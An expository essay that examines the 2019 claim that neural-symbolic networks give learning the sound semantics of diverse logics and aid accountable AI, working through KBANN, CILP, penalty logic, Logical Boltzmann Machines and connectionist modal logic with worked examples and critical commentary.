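# Neural-symbolic networks, the semantics of different logics, and accountable AI

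## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Neural-symbolic computing is a field of artificial intelligence that combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with knowledge written by people in a formal language, usually a logic. It joins two traditions, which Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe in *Deep Learning for AI*. In their account, the logic-inspired tradition treats sequential reasoning as the essence of intelligence and gives computers hand-designed symbols and rules of inference, while the brain-inspired tradition puts learning from data at the centre and works on the rules that modify a network's connections. Hand-written rules tend to fail on noisy material such as photographs, and a network trained on data gives little indication of why it produced a particular output. Researchers in the field hope that each approach will make up for the other's weakness.

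In *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) call Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 neuron model arguably the first neural-symbolic system, since it covered Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". They describe the usual work of the field as a cycle in which researchers translate background knowledge into a network, train the network on further examples, run it to draw conclusions, and extract symbolic knowledge from it.

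In 2019 six researchers in Europe, Brazil, Japan and Australia surveyed this work and drew a larger conclusion from it. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, write that building networks with a logical structure makes them comprehensible and compositional, and that this allows integrated learning and reasoning under different logical systems. The result, they continue, is a set of research lines in which "learning is endowed with the sound semantics of diverse logics", and this in turn "contributes towards" explainable and accountable AI. The argument has four steps:

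1. A logical structure makes a network compositional and comprehensible.
2. Networks with such a structure can learn and reason under several logics.
3. What these networks learn keeps the semantics of the logic.
4. Learning of this kind helps to make AI systems explainable and accountable.

These steps need different kinds of evidence. A theorem can establish whether a network computes a given logic, at least for the weights its designers chose. Training changes those weights, so a further proof or a measurement is needed to show that the network still computes the logic. Comprehensibility depends on who has to understand the network. Accountability depends on institutions as well, since it usually means that someone must answer to a forum for their conduct.

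The 2019 wording is modest in places. "Contributes towards" is compatible with a small contribution, and the sound semantics appears as a feature of "interesting research lines" rather than as a finished result. The work is a survey that collects theorems and applications from two decades of research. It contains no experiment on accountability and never defines the word, although the abstract, introduction and conclusion all use it. In the introduction, the authors mention the worries of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking about the accountability of AI, and then call for interpretability and explainability "alongside" accountability. They therefore seem to regard accountability as more than explanation, but they don't say what else it involves.

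### Units, weights and gradients

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, joined by connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight, which measures the connection's strength and may be negative. A unit computes its activation by multiplying the activation of each sending unit by the weight of the connection and adding the results. An activation function then usually adjusts the sum, for instance by squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. Input units hold the data (such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture), output units hold the answer, and any units in between are called hidden units.

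Learning means finding good weights. The designer chooses a training set of inputs with their desired outputs, and a loss, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this step many thousands of times.

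Suppose a single unit has inputs 1 and 0.5 with weights 0.8 and −0.4, and no activation function. Its output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the desired output is 1 and the loss is the squared difference, the loss is 0.16, and the gradient is −0.8 for the first weight and −0.4 for the second. Both weights should therefore rise, the first by twice as much. Subtracting one tenth of the gradient from each weight gives 0.88 and −0.36, which raises the output to 0.70 and reduces the loss to 0.09. In a network with several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients by working backwards from the output.

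Two features of this training procedure matter when adding logic to a network. Training adjusts weights only to reduce the loss, so it does not assign a meaning to any hidden unit. It also requires quantities that change gradually, whereas a statement that is simply true or false jumps between two values, leaving no slope to follow. Much of the technical work in the field replaces this jump with something smoother, such as a degree of truth or a probability.

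### Formulas, models and sound inference

A logic begins with a syntax, a set of rules that fix which strings of symbols count as formulas. The 2019 survey uses a small example with three formulas:

A ← B ∧ C

B ← C ∧ ¬D ∧ E

D ← E

The arrow means "if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not", so the last line reads "D if E". The part to the left of the arrow is the rule's head, and the part to the right is its body. Syntax covers only the form of the rules, so the letters have no meaning yet.

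A semantics gives formulas their meaning by assigning each one a value once its symbols have an interpretation. In classical logic the values are true and false, and an if-then rule is false only when its body is true and its head is false. A model of a theory is an assignment of values to the letters that makes all the theory's formulas true. (In machine learning, "model" instead means a trained network.) Five letters have 32 possible assignments, of which 21 are models of the three rules above. For example, any assignment with E true and D false violates the last rule. The body of the middle rule requires that same combination, so we can tell without any data that the middle rule never forces B to be true in a model.

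Inference is the derivation of new formulas from given ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, it is sound when no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Deriving D from E and the rule D ← E is sound because D is true whenever both premises are true. Deriving E from D and the same rule is unsound because D can be true while E is false. The converse property, completeness, means that the system can derive every conclusion that follows from the premises.

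Strictly speaking, soundness is a property of inference with respect to a semantics, not of the semantics itself. The natural reading of "the sound semantics of diverse logics" is that a network's outputs agree with what the semantics of the chosen logic prescribes. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues also write of a "sound mapping" between rules and networks. This is a separate requirement, because a logic can have sound rules of inference while the network meant to implement it gives wrong answers. Someone has to prove that the mapping is correct, and the proof covers only the networks that meet its conditions. The survey does not always require exact agreement, since it allows a network to carry out the logic "exactly or approximately".

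"Diverse logics" means that classical true-or-false logic is only one of the systems considered. Modal logics deal with what is necessary or possible, temporal logics with what holds at different times, and epistemic logics with what different agents know. A nonmonotonic logic allows new information to overturn an earlier conclusion, as when one concludes that a bird flies and then learns that it is a penguin. Fuzzy semantics gives a formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and probabilistic semantics gives it the total probability of the cases in which it is true. Each of these has its own standard of correctness, so a proof that a network respects one does not show that it respects another.

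### Two meanings of "compositional"

The claim depends heavily on compositionality, a word with two meanings in this literature. One comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. It illustrates this with the logician Gottlob Frege's view that a name refers to an object and a predicate such as "conquered" refers to a function that takes two objects and returns a truth-value. "Caesar conquered Gaul" is then true, and replacing "Caesar" with "Cicero" makes it false, without a separate convention for the new sentence. Formal languages often have this property by design, which is why a person who knows what "and" and "not" mean can work out the meaning of a formula they have never seen.

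The other meaning comes from engineering, where a compositional system is one built from modules with stated inputs and outputs. The 2019 survey says that neural-symbolic systems "are modular and seek to have the property of compositionality", which presents modularity as a fact and compositionality as an aim. Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) do not keep this distinction in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, where they summarise the survey's conclusion as a claim about combining symbolic and sub-symbolic modules, "in other words, the compositionality of neuro-symbolic systems".

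A system can have either property without the other. An engineer can connect two networks through a clean interface even if nobody can interpret the numbers that pass between them. The system is then modular, but its parts have no meanings from which to build the meaning of the whole. Conversely, a single network might in principle compute the value of every formula correctly without having separable parts. Besold and colleagues say that modularity serves "comprehensibility and maintenance", but they do not consider it strictly necessary, because training can also start from an unstructured network and shape its ability to process symbols.

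Modules help an engineer find and replace a faulty part, but pointing to the parts of a logical structure explains an output only if each part has a meaning and contributes that same meaning wherever it occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the older dispute over whether neural networks could be a theory of thought is usually about whether thoughts have meaningful constituents, and whether those constituents contribute the same thing to every thought in which they appear. A diagram with labelled boxes does not show whether the parts of a trained network meet these conditions.

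### Adding handwritten digits

A small task used throughout the field illustrates these ideas. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) built it from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits. For example, images of a 3 and a 5 come with the label 8, and no label gives the value of a single image.

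The DeepProbLog system has a neural part and a logical part. The neural part is a network that takes one image and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The logical part is a rule that defines addition: two images X and Y have the sum Z if the digits they show add up to Z. People write this rule, and training changes only the digit network.

The sum alone is enough to train the network, because the rule converts an error in the sum into a correction for each image. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, and the probability of the answer 8 is the total of their probabilities. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 5, and gives the second image 0.1 for 3 and 0.9 for 5. The pair 3 and 5 then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the pair 5 and 3 has 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the answer 8 has probability 0.58. Raising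 the first image's probability for 3 increases this total nine times as fast as raising its probability for 5. The gradient therefore moves the network towards reading the first image as a 3, although that image has no label of its own.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that they trained to sort pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. Their longer account, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), reports that DeepProbLog learned faster and reached a higher accuracy. They attribute this to the ordinary network having to cope with 100 combinations of digits, while the network inside DeepProbLog has to recognise only ten digits. They also point out in the 2018 work that the trained digit network can be used for numbers of several digits without more training, which a classifier with 19 fixed outputs cannot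 do.

The comparison is uneven because only one of the two systems received the definition of addition. It shows the value of correct background knowledge when someone can supply it, and arithmetic is one of the most favourable cases. Researchers have since made the task harder by using longer numbers. In *DeepProofLog* (2025), each example contains two rows of N images, and the label is the sum of the two N-digit numbers they show. The logic program adds the numbers one position at a time and passes on the carry.

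The task is also a convenient test of the 2019 claim. Anyone can read the rule for addition, and it has an exact semantics. But the rule does not guarantee that the output named "3" responds to pictures of threes, because the training labels contain only sums. Some sums identify both digits, since only two zeros make 0 and only two nines make 18. Most sums fit several pairs of digits, so a high score on sums does not directly measure how well the system recognises digits.

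### The restatement of 2020

A year later, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), two of the six authors, restated the case as a programme for what they called the third wave of AI. *Neurosymbolic AI* uses the newer name for the field and lists five ingredients: gradient-based optimisation, modularity, a symbolic language, reasoning, and constraint satisfaction. They treat the compositionality of a logic's semantics and the modularity of a system as separate attributes, which clears up the ambiguity in the earlier paper. They also report a case in which a modular design was not enough. When researchers extracted rules layer by layer from a deep network of stacked modules, the loss of accuracy could compound from one layer to the next. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb take this as a sign that the network's knowledge was less modular than desired.

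They are also more exact about which logics the argument covers. They say that correspondence with neural networks has been proved for propositional, nonmonotonic, modal, epistemic and temporal logic. It still has to be proved for first-order logic, in which statements can be about all or some individuals in a domain, and for higher-order logic, in which they can also be about all or some properties. Because of this gap, researchers began translating logical statements into the network's loss and leaving its architecture unchanged. Training then penalizes the network for violating a statement. They describe the trained network and the logic as communicating modules of a hybrid system, in which the network no longer implements the logic itself. This considerably weakens the third step of the argument, because a penalty encourages agreement with the logic but does not guarantee it.

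The authors concede that a very large set of rules may be no easier to understand than a large network. But they argue that rules are still useful for explaining individual cases, because they can provide a proof that traces the steps to a particular outcome, whereas a network can provide only a record of how activation spread through it. They add that an explanation must match the network it is supposed to explain, and they criticise popular explanation methods for dropping that test.

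D'Avila Garcez and Lamb come closest to an argument about accountability in a passage on human oversight. Organisations often keep an expert "in the loop" who may become accountable for the decisions, but the system has processed far more data than the expert could check and has already selected what the expert sees. They expect the expert to feel less and less able to overrule it. Their remedy is to extract knowledge from the network and let users question the system. Without this, they write, the decision maker will "not be in control". The argument is plausible but limited. It makes explanation a condition of control, but they don't say who may call the decision maker to account or what should happen then. They also don't test the argument on any actual decision maker.

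## Building propositional rules into a network

There are two classical ways to write a theory into a network before any training. One turns each if-then rule into weighted connections, so that running the network applies the rules. The other turns the theory into an energy function, which assigns a number to every state of the network, and reasons by searching for the states with the lowest number. Both methods use propositional logic, whose smallest parts are whole statements such as "it is raining". Both have correctness proofs, but the proofs refer to different semantics, and the two methods can give different answers to the same question, for example when the rules are A ← B ∧ C, B ← C ∧ ¬D ∧ E and D ← E.

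### The fixed-point operator

Suppose that C and E are true. In classical logic the last rule then makes D true, so the middle rule places no restriction on B. If B is true, A must be true too. This leaves three models: A and B are both false, both are true, or A is true and B is false. Logic programming uses a stricter semantics, which accepts a proposition as true only if some rule or given fact supports it. Nothing supports B here, and without B nothing supports A, so both are false.

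The fixed-point operator makes this idea exact. It takes the set of propositions that are currently true and returns the heads of all rules whose bodies are true in that set. A condition such as ¬D counts as true when D is not in the set. With C and E true throughout, repeated application gives the following sequence:

| Step | True propositions | Heads of the rules whose bodies are now true |
|---|---|---|
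| 0 | C, E | B, D |
| 1 | B, C, D, E | A, D |
| 2 | A, C, D, E | D |
| 3 | C, D, E | D |

At the start nothing has established D, so the middle rule produces B. One step later D is true and B loses its support. A lasts one step longer than B because A's rule uses B's value from the previous step. The operator leaves the set {C, D, E} unchanged, so this set is a fixed point and the process stops.

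Some programs never settle. With the rule A ← ¬A, A switches between true and false forever. The rules A ← ¬B and B ← ¬A have two fixed points, one with only A true and one with only B true, but if A and B both start false, they switch together between true and false forever.

A program always settles if no proposition depends on itself through a chain of rules. The propositions at the bottom of the chain reach their final values first, those that depend only on them follow one step later, and so on up the chain. The result is the same from any starting state. In the example, D depends on E, B depends on D, and A depends on B, which accounts for the three steps in the table. A program without negation also settles, even if it contains loops, if it starts from the given facts alone, because each step can only add propositions and there are finitely many to add.

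### KBANN

According to d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) was the first system to let networks learn with background knowledge. Towell and Shavlik designed it for approximately correct rules (*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, 1994). Experts can rarely write a complete and correct set of rules, while a network that learns only from examples makes no use of what experts know. KBANN translates the rules into a network and then trains it on classified examples, and this training can correct the rules.

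The translation turns the facts that support a conclusion into input units, intermediate conclusions into hidden units, and final conclusions into output units. Each dependency in a rule becomes a weighted connection. The units have a logistic activation function, whose value is close to 1 when the incoming sum is well above the unit's bias and close to 0 when it is well below.

Such a unit can carry out a rule if each positive condition has weight W, each negated condition has weight −W, and the bias is (p − ½)W, where p is the number of positive conditions. For B ← C ∧ ¬D ∧ E, the bias is 1.5W. When C and E are true and D is false, the unit receives 2W, which is W/2 above the bias, so it switches on. If D becomes true, or if C or E becomes false, the sum drops to W or lower and the unit switches off.

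A single unit cannot always represent two rules with the same head. Suppose that A follows from B and C together, and also from D and E together. The weights of B and C must add up to at least the unit's threshold, and so must those of D and E, so the four weights total at least twice the threshold. Then either B and D together or C and E together must also reach the threshold, and the unit would switch on even when neither rule applies. KBANN avoids this by rewriting the rules so that each rule with several conditions establishes its own intermediate proposition, and either of these propositions establishes A.

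At this stage the network represents only what the rules mention. KBANN therefore adds input units for other features that an expert considers relevant and, if the user asks for them, extra hidden units. It also adds connections of weight zero between neighbouring layers, so that training can learn dependencies that the rules omit. Finally, it shifts all the weights by small random amounts, because units with identical weights would otherwise receive identical corrections. The shifts are too small to change the network's classifications, which still match those of the rules when training by backpropagation begins. Towell and Shavlik allow only propositional rules without loops. They say they exclude loops to simplify training, and variables because learning algorithms could not handle them.

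They tested KBANN on two problems in DNA sequence analysis. The better known is promoter recognition, which involves deciding whether a stretch of DNA contains a promoter, a site where a cell begins to read a gene. On these data sets, KBANN's networks classified unseen examples better than a wide variety of other learning systems and several techniques that biologists had proposed. The comparison included EITHER and Labyrinth-k, which revise the symbolic rules directly and use no neural network. KBANN could also make good use of rule sets that contained considerable false information. Besold and colleagues later cited this work to support the view that theory and data together are more effective than purely symbolic or purely neural systems, but two problems from one science are narrow support for such a general view.

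### CILP and its theorem

*The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) introduced CILP, which was inspired by KBANN and added the repetition that the fixed-point operator requires. A CILP network has an input unit for each proposition, a hidden unit for each rule, and an output unit for each head. Connections run from a rule's conditions to its hidden unit, and from there to its head, so one pass applies every rule once. Feedback connections of weight 1 carry each output back to the input unit for the same proposition, and the next pass applies the rules again.

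For the three example rules, the network has five input units, three hidden units and three output units, one each for A, B and D. C and E have no rules, so their input units stay at the value for true.

Activations in a CILP network lie between −1 and 1. A unit that receives a total input of x has the activation 2/(1 + e^(−βx)) − 1, where β controls the steepness of the curve. The activation never quite reaches 1 or −1, so the designer chooses a truth threshold called Amin. An activation of at least Amin counts as true, and one of −Amin or lower counts as false. Values in between have no logical meaning, and the weights must prevent them.

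Let m be the number of conditions in the longest rule or the largest number of rules with the same head, whichever is greater. The threshold and the weight W must satisfy two conditions:

Amin > (m − 1)/(m + 1)

W ≥ (2/β) · ln((1 + Amin)/(1 − Amin)) / (m(Amin − 1) + Amin + 1)

Positive conditions have the weight W, negated conditions have −W, and the connection from a rule to its head also has W. The biases follow from thresholds, which each unit subtracts from its incoming sum:

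- for the hidden unit of a rule with k conditions, (1 + Amin)(k − 1)W/2;
- for the output unit of a head with μ rules, (1 + Amin)(1 − μ)W/2.

These formulas come from a worst-case calculation. A rule is hardest to activate when all k conditions are barely true, so each contributes only Amin · W. It is hardest to keep inactive when one condition is barely false and the others are completely true. The hidden unit's threshold lies halfway between the total inputs in these two cases. Its distance from either is (W/2)(k(Amin − 1) + Amin + 1), which is positive only if Amin exceeds (k − 1)/(k + 1). W must then be large enough for this distance to push the activation above Amin in the first case and below −Amin in the second. The output units' thresholds are derived the same way, except that one active rule is enough to establish a head.

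In the example, the longest rule has three conditions and each head has one rule, so m is 3 and Amin must exceed 0.5. With Amin = 0.6 and β = 1, the logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.386, and the denominator is 0.4, so W must be at least 6.93. If the designer picks 7, the threshold is 5.6 for the first rule, 11.2 for the second and 0 for the third. All three output units have a threshold of 0.

At step 0 the second rule's unit receives 7 from C, 7 from E and 7 from D, because D's value of −1 is multiplied by a weight of −7. The total of 21 is 9.8 above the threshold, so the unit is almost fully active and B becomes true. By the next step D is true and contributes about −7. The total drops to 7, which is 4.2 below the threshold, and the unit's activation falls to about −0.97. B becomes false again, which matches the table.

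The calculation assumes only that each input in the next round is at least Amin or at most −Amin. Every output meets this condition, so small deviations from 1 and −1 cannot build up over many passes. The core of the theorem is that a network with one hidden layer can compute the fixed-point operator of any propositional logic program, including programs with negation. If the program settles, the network with feedback settles on the same answer. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues write that such networks "approximate" the operator, but only the activations are approximate, and the truth-values are correct.

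*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and Garcez, 2022) illustrates the settling with simple units that are either on or off. The example program makes C true if A or B is true, and makes A true as a fact. The network starts in a wrong state, with A false and B and C true. The first update corrects A and B but turns C off, because the hidden unit has not yet responded to B's old value. The second update turns C back on, and the network then stays in that state, with A and C true and B false.

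The book chapter *Theory Refinement in Neural Networks* describes a CILP network's answer as the program's stable model. A set of propositions is a stable model if, after the set is used to decide every negated condition, the remaining rules derive exactly that set. The set {C, D, E} is a stable model because D removes the rule for B, and the facts C and E together with the rule D ← E derive only C, D and E.

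The theorem requires the weights to satisfy the two inequalities, but training can violate them. The settings that make the logic reliable also slow down learning. With β = 1, the slope of the activation function is 0.5 at zero but only about 0.002 at an activation of 0.998, which is typical of the output units in the example. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope, so at first it makes only very small corrections to the weights that encode the rules.

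### From individuals to propositions

Many useful rules are about individuals and their relations. A rule in chemistry might be that a compound is mutagenic if it has two atoms joined by a certain kind of bond. CILP has no variables, so it cannot represent this rule directly. *Relational Learning by Using Bottom Clauses into C-IL2P* (França, 2012) extended CILP to CILP++, which first converts such knowledge into propositions, a step called propositionalisation.

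The method writes everything the background knowledge contains about one example as a single long rule, called the example's bottom clause. For a compound, the rule's body might list each bond and the type of each atom, with variables in place of the atoms' names. Each condition in the body then becomes a true-or-false input to the network. The network receives a new compound as a list of the conditions it meets, and the rest of the system works as in CILP.

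The conversion is efficient and suits neural networks well, but d'Avila Garcez and colleagues point out serious disadvantages. The conversion seems to generate many irrelevant clauses, and long clauses lead to very large networks. If the language contains functions that can apply to their own results, such as "the successor of", the number of possible terms is infinite. They also regard it as an open question how a network could generalise these clauses, since CILP++ learns and adjusts its rules only at the propositional level. The theorem about CILP therefore covers only the propositions the conversion produces, not first-order logic in general.

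### Penalty logic

A network of if-then rules passes information only from the body of a rule to its head. If D is false, classical logic lets us conclude from D ← E that E is also false, but a CILP network has no connection for this inference. Penalty logic, which Gadi Pinkas developed in the 1990s, removes the restriction by using a symmetric network, in which every connection works in both directions. The units change their values in ways that tend to lower the network's energy function.

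In penalty logic each formula has a weight, and the energy of a state is the total weight of the formulas it violates. If the theory has models, they are exactly the states of lowest energy, which is 0. If it has none, the lowest-energy states are those whose violated formulas have the smallest total weight.

Take the formula (x ⊕ y) ↔ z, where ⊕ is "exclusive or": z is true exactly when one of x and y is true but not both. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its penalty energy is

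E = 4xyz − 2xy − 2xz − 2yz + x + y + z.

If x and y are true and z is false, the expression equals −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, and the assignment is a model. If all three are true, it equals 4 − 6 + 3 = 1, and the formula is false. The term 4xyz is difficult to build into a network because it links three units, while an ordinary connection links two. A designer can replace such terms by adding hidden units, but this can be laborious, and the resulting network may be hard to train.

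The weights make it possible to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. A standard example, the Nixon diamond, has two rules with weight 1000, that Nixon is a Republican and that he is a Quaker, and two with weight 10, that Republicans tend not to be pacifists and that Quakers tend to be. If we know only that someone is a Quaker, the single lowest-energy state makes that person a pacifist. If we then learn that the person is Nixon, he must be both a Republican and a Quaker, and either answer about pacifism violates one rule of weight 10. The two states have the same energy, so the earlier conclusion no longer follows.

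### Logical Boltzmann Machines

Tran and Garcez (2021), in *Logical Boltzmann Machines*, found a more direct translation. They use restricted Boltzmann machines, networks with one visible and one hidden layer and no connections within a layer. The visible units x stand for the propositions. The energy of such a network is

E(x, h) = −Σ w_ij x_i h_j − Σ a_i x_i − Σ b_j h_j,

where w_ij is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and a_i and b_j are the biases. It contains products of only two units, so the term 4xyz from penalty logic has no direct place in it.

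The translation begins by rewriting the formula as a list of alternatives, each of which is a conjunction of propositions and negated propositions. At most one alternative may be true under any assignment, a condition that Tran and Garcez call strict disjunctive normal form. Each alternative j receives one hidden unit h_j and adds this term to the energy:

−h_j (number of its positive propositions that are true − number of its negated propositions that are true − number of its positive propositions + ε)

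Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the assignment satisfies the alternative, the bracket equals ε, and switching the hidden unit on lowers the energy by ε. Each violation subtracts 1 from the bracket, which makes it negative, so the energy is lowest when the unit is off and contributes 0. Since at most one alternative can hold, the lowest energy for a given assignment is −ε if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The truth-value of the formula is therefore −1/ε times this lowest energy.

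The exclusive-or formula has four alternatives: all three propositions are false, or exactly two of them are true, which can happen in three ways. With ε = 0.5 the energy is

E = −h₁(−x − y − z + 0.5) − h₂(x + y − z − 1.5) − h₃(x − y + z − 1.5) − h₄(−x + y + z − 1.5).

The published formula misprints the third bracket as a repeat of the second. If x and z are true and y is false, the third bracket is 0.5 and the others are negative, so the lowest energy is −0.5. If all three are true, every bracket is negative and the lowest energy is 0. The same network can be used to infer any variable from the other two. If x and y are fixed, the lowest-energy state gives z, and if x and z are fixed, it gives y. Penalty logic also needs four hidden units once its energy is converted into this form, so the method here is simpler but doesn't produce a smaller network.

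Any propositional formula has a strict form, but it can be very long. A rule with k conditions and a single head needs only k + 1 alternatives, but writing out every satisfying row of a truth table can require exponentially many. Tran, Mota and Garcez (2025) avoid some of this length in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* by translating each clause of a theory separately and adding the energies. The lowest energy for an assignment is −ε times the number of clauses it satisfies.

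This method gives a different result from CILP for the three rules at the start. With C and E fixed as true, all three classical models satisfy every rule and have the same energy, −3ε. The network may settle in any of them, including the one in which A and B are true, whereas a CILP network always ends with A and B false. Each network is correct under its own semantics, but an energy function for the classical formulas can't be relied on to give the single answer of a logic program.

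### Finding the lowest energy

The theorem identifies the lowest-energy states but does not guarantee that a network will reach them. Tran and Garcez first tested the search on formulas that require M propositions and at least one of N others to be true. They used Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws new values for the hidden units and then for the visible units, favoring lower energy. With M = 20 and N = 10, there are about a billion assignments, of which 1,023 satisfy the formula. The sampler found all 1,023 after about 7.5 million samples, and every assignment it accepted was correct.

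The perfect accuracy follows from the theorem, since the sampler accepted assignments based on their energy. The coverage is an experimental result, but these formulas are easy to solve by inspection, because all M propositions must be true and at least one of the N others must be true.

Tran and colleagues later used random satisfiability problems, which have no such obvious structure. Gibbs sampling found solutions for problems with fewer than 40 variables but often got stuck on larger ones. Gradient methods, which work on a smoothed version of the energy, tended to get stuck above 20 variables. Dual annealing and differential evolution, two general-purpose optimisers that search more widely, succeeded with up to 100 variables. When sampling made no progress for 1,000 steps, the researchers concluded that the formula was "likely unsatisfiable". This is a guess, because a sampler can also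 get stuck in a state that has lower energy than its neighbours but not the lowest energy overall.

They also compared the network with Loandra, a conventional solver, on six problems in which the aim is to satisfy as many of 1,260 clauses as possible. Each program had 300 seconds per problem. Loandra satisfied 1,089 clauses on average and the Logical Boltzmann Machine about 1,079, and Loandra did better on five of the six problems. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet compete with the best solvers, some of which can handle millions of variables and clauses. The reason to use the network must therefore be that it can learn as well as reason.

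### Learning from rules and examples

The main test of learning used seven data sets with both examples and background knowledge. They cover mutagenic molecules, chess endgames (KRK), relations within a university department (UW-CSE) and four properties of possible drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Tran and Garcez compared the Logical Boltzmann Machine with three other systems: Aleph, a symbolic program that learns rules from examples; CILP++; and an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine that started without rules. The table gives the percentage of held-out examples that each system answered correctly.

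| Data set | Logical Boltzmann Machine | Ordinary Boltzmann machine | CILP++ | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 96.28 | 95.55 | 91.70 | 80.85 |
| KRK | 99.80 | 99.70 | 98.42 | 99.60 |
| UW-CSE | 89.43 | 89.14 | 70.01 | 84.91 |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 78.25 | 79.13 | 78.99 | 78.71 |
| Alzheimer's, acetyl | 66.82 | 62.93 | 65.47 | 69.46 |
| Alzheimer's, memory | 71.84 | 68.54 | 60.44 | 68.57 |
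| Alzheimer's, toxic | 84.95 | 82.71 | 81.73 | 80.50 |

The Logical Boltzmann Machine scores highest on five of the seven data sets. Comparing it with the ordinary Boltzmann machine is the fairest way to measure what the rules contribute, because both use the same type of network. On the first three sets, the difference is less than one percentage point and Tran and colleagues' confidence intervals overlap. The advantage is clearer on the acetyl, memory and toxic sets, at about two to four points. The figures for Aleph and CILP++ come from an earlier publication, not from a new run under the same conditions.

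This training could change all the weights, including those that came from the rules. The scores therefore show that a network can benefit from starting with rules, but they give no evidence that the trained network's energy still corresponds to the original formulas.

Tran and colleagues also placed a Logical Boltzmann Machine on top of image-recognition networks to predict which objects in a picture are parts of others. The rule was that one object is part of another exactly when its type is normally part of the other's type, as a screen is part of a television. This is a first-order rule, but the image networks convert each case into four true-or-false values, so the Boltzmann machine handles only propositions. It scored 0.645 on a scale up to 1, against 0.598 for Logic Tensor Networks, a system that puts degrees of truth into the loss, and 0.644 for another neural-symbolic system. Only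 the Logical Boltzmann Machine was given the rule, so we can't tell how much of any advantage came from the encoding and how much from the extra knowledge.

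## Modal, temporal and intuitionistic logic in groups of networks

A CILP network holds one truth-value for each proposition, which is not enough to represent statements about what might be the case, what a person knows, or what will be true tomorrow. From the early 2000s, researchers extended CILP to such statements by connecting several networks, and the 2019 claim about "diverse logics" rests largely on this work. *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning* (d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, 2009) is a book-length account of it.

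### Possible worlds

Modal logic adds the operators □ ("necessarily") and ◇ ("possibly") to propositional logic. Their usual semantics, which goes back to Saul Kripke and Jaakko Hintikka, evaluates formulas at possible worlds. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are accessible from which, and a truth-value for every proposition at every world. The formula □q is true at a world if q is true at all the worlds accessible from it, and ◇q is true if q is true at one or more of them. If worlds 2 and 3 are accessible from world 1, and q is true only at world 2, then ◇q is true at world 1 and □q is false there.

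The same definition covers other subjects if we read the accessibility relation differently. For knowledge, the accessible worlds are those consistent with a person's information, and the person knows q if q is true at all of them. For time, the accessible worlds are later moments.

### One network for each world

Connectionist Modal Logic builds a CILP network for each world and gives □q and ◇q units of their own, as if they were further propositions. The designer labels each rule with the world where it applies and lists which worlds are accessible from which. In one of the book's examples, worlds 2 and 3 are accessible from world 1, and the rules are:

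- world 1: □q ← r and r ← ◇s
- world 2: s
- world 3: ◇p ← q

Inside each network the rules work as they do in CILP. Connections between the networks then carry out four further rules:

- If □q is true at a world, q is true at every world accessible from it.
- If q is true at every world accessible from a given world, □q is true there.
- If q is true at one or more accessible worlds, ◇q is true.
- If ◇q is true at a world, q is true at one particular accessible world, which the designer picks in advance.

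In the example, s at world 2 makes ◇s true at world 1. This establishes r, and r establishes □q. The connections from □q then make q true at worlds 2 and 3, and at world 3 q establishes ◇p. (The book gives the last result as ◇s, evidently a misprint, since no rule produces ◇s at world 3.)

Each connection between networks passes through an extra hidden unit whose output is either 1 or 0. The unit for □q must act as an "and" over the accessible worlds, and the unit for ◇q as an "or". If q is true at all k accessible worlds, the "and" unit receives at least k·Amin, where Amin is CILP's truth threshold. If q is false at one of them, the unit receives at most k − 1 − Amin. Its own threshold must lie between these two numbers. Similarly, the threshold of the "or" unit must lie between −k·Amin and Amin − (k − 1). Both intervals exist only if Amin is greater than (k − 1)/(k + 1). For two accessible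 worlds and Amin = 0.6, the "and" threshold can be anything between 0.4 and 1.2, and the "or" threshold between −1.2 and −0.4.

The book mistakenly calculates the example's weights using the total number of networks, three, instead of the number of connected worlds. This gives the "or" unit for ◇s a threshold of −1.6. The unit's only incoming connection never carries less than −1, so the unit would switch on even if s were false. The mistake is harmless here because s is a fact.

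### What the theorem covers

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues prove that for every program of this kind there is a group of networks that computes its modal fixed-point operator. This operator applies the rules of all the worlds once, together with the four rules that connect them. As with CILP, the networks settle if the program does. The theorem is restricted to rules without variables and to a finite list of worlds.

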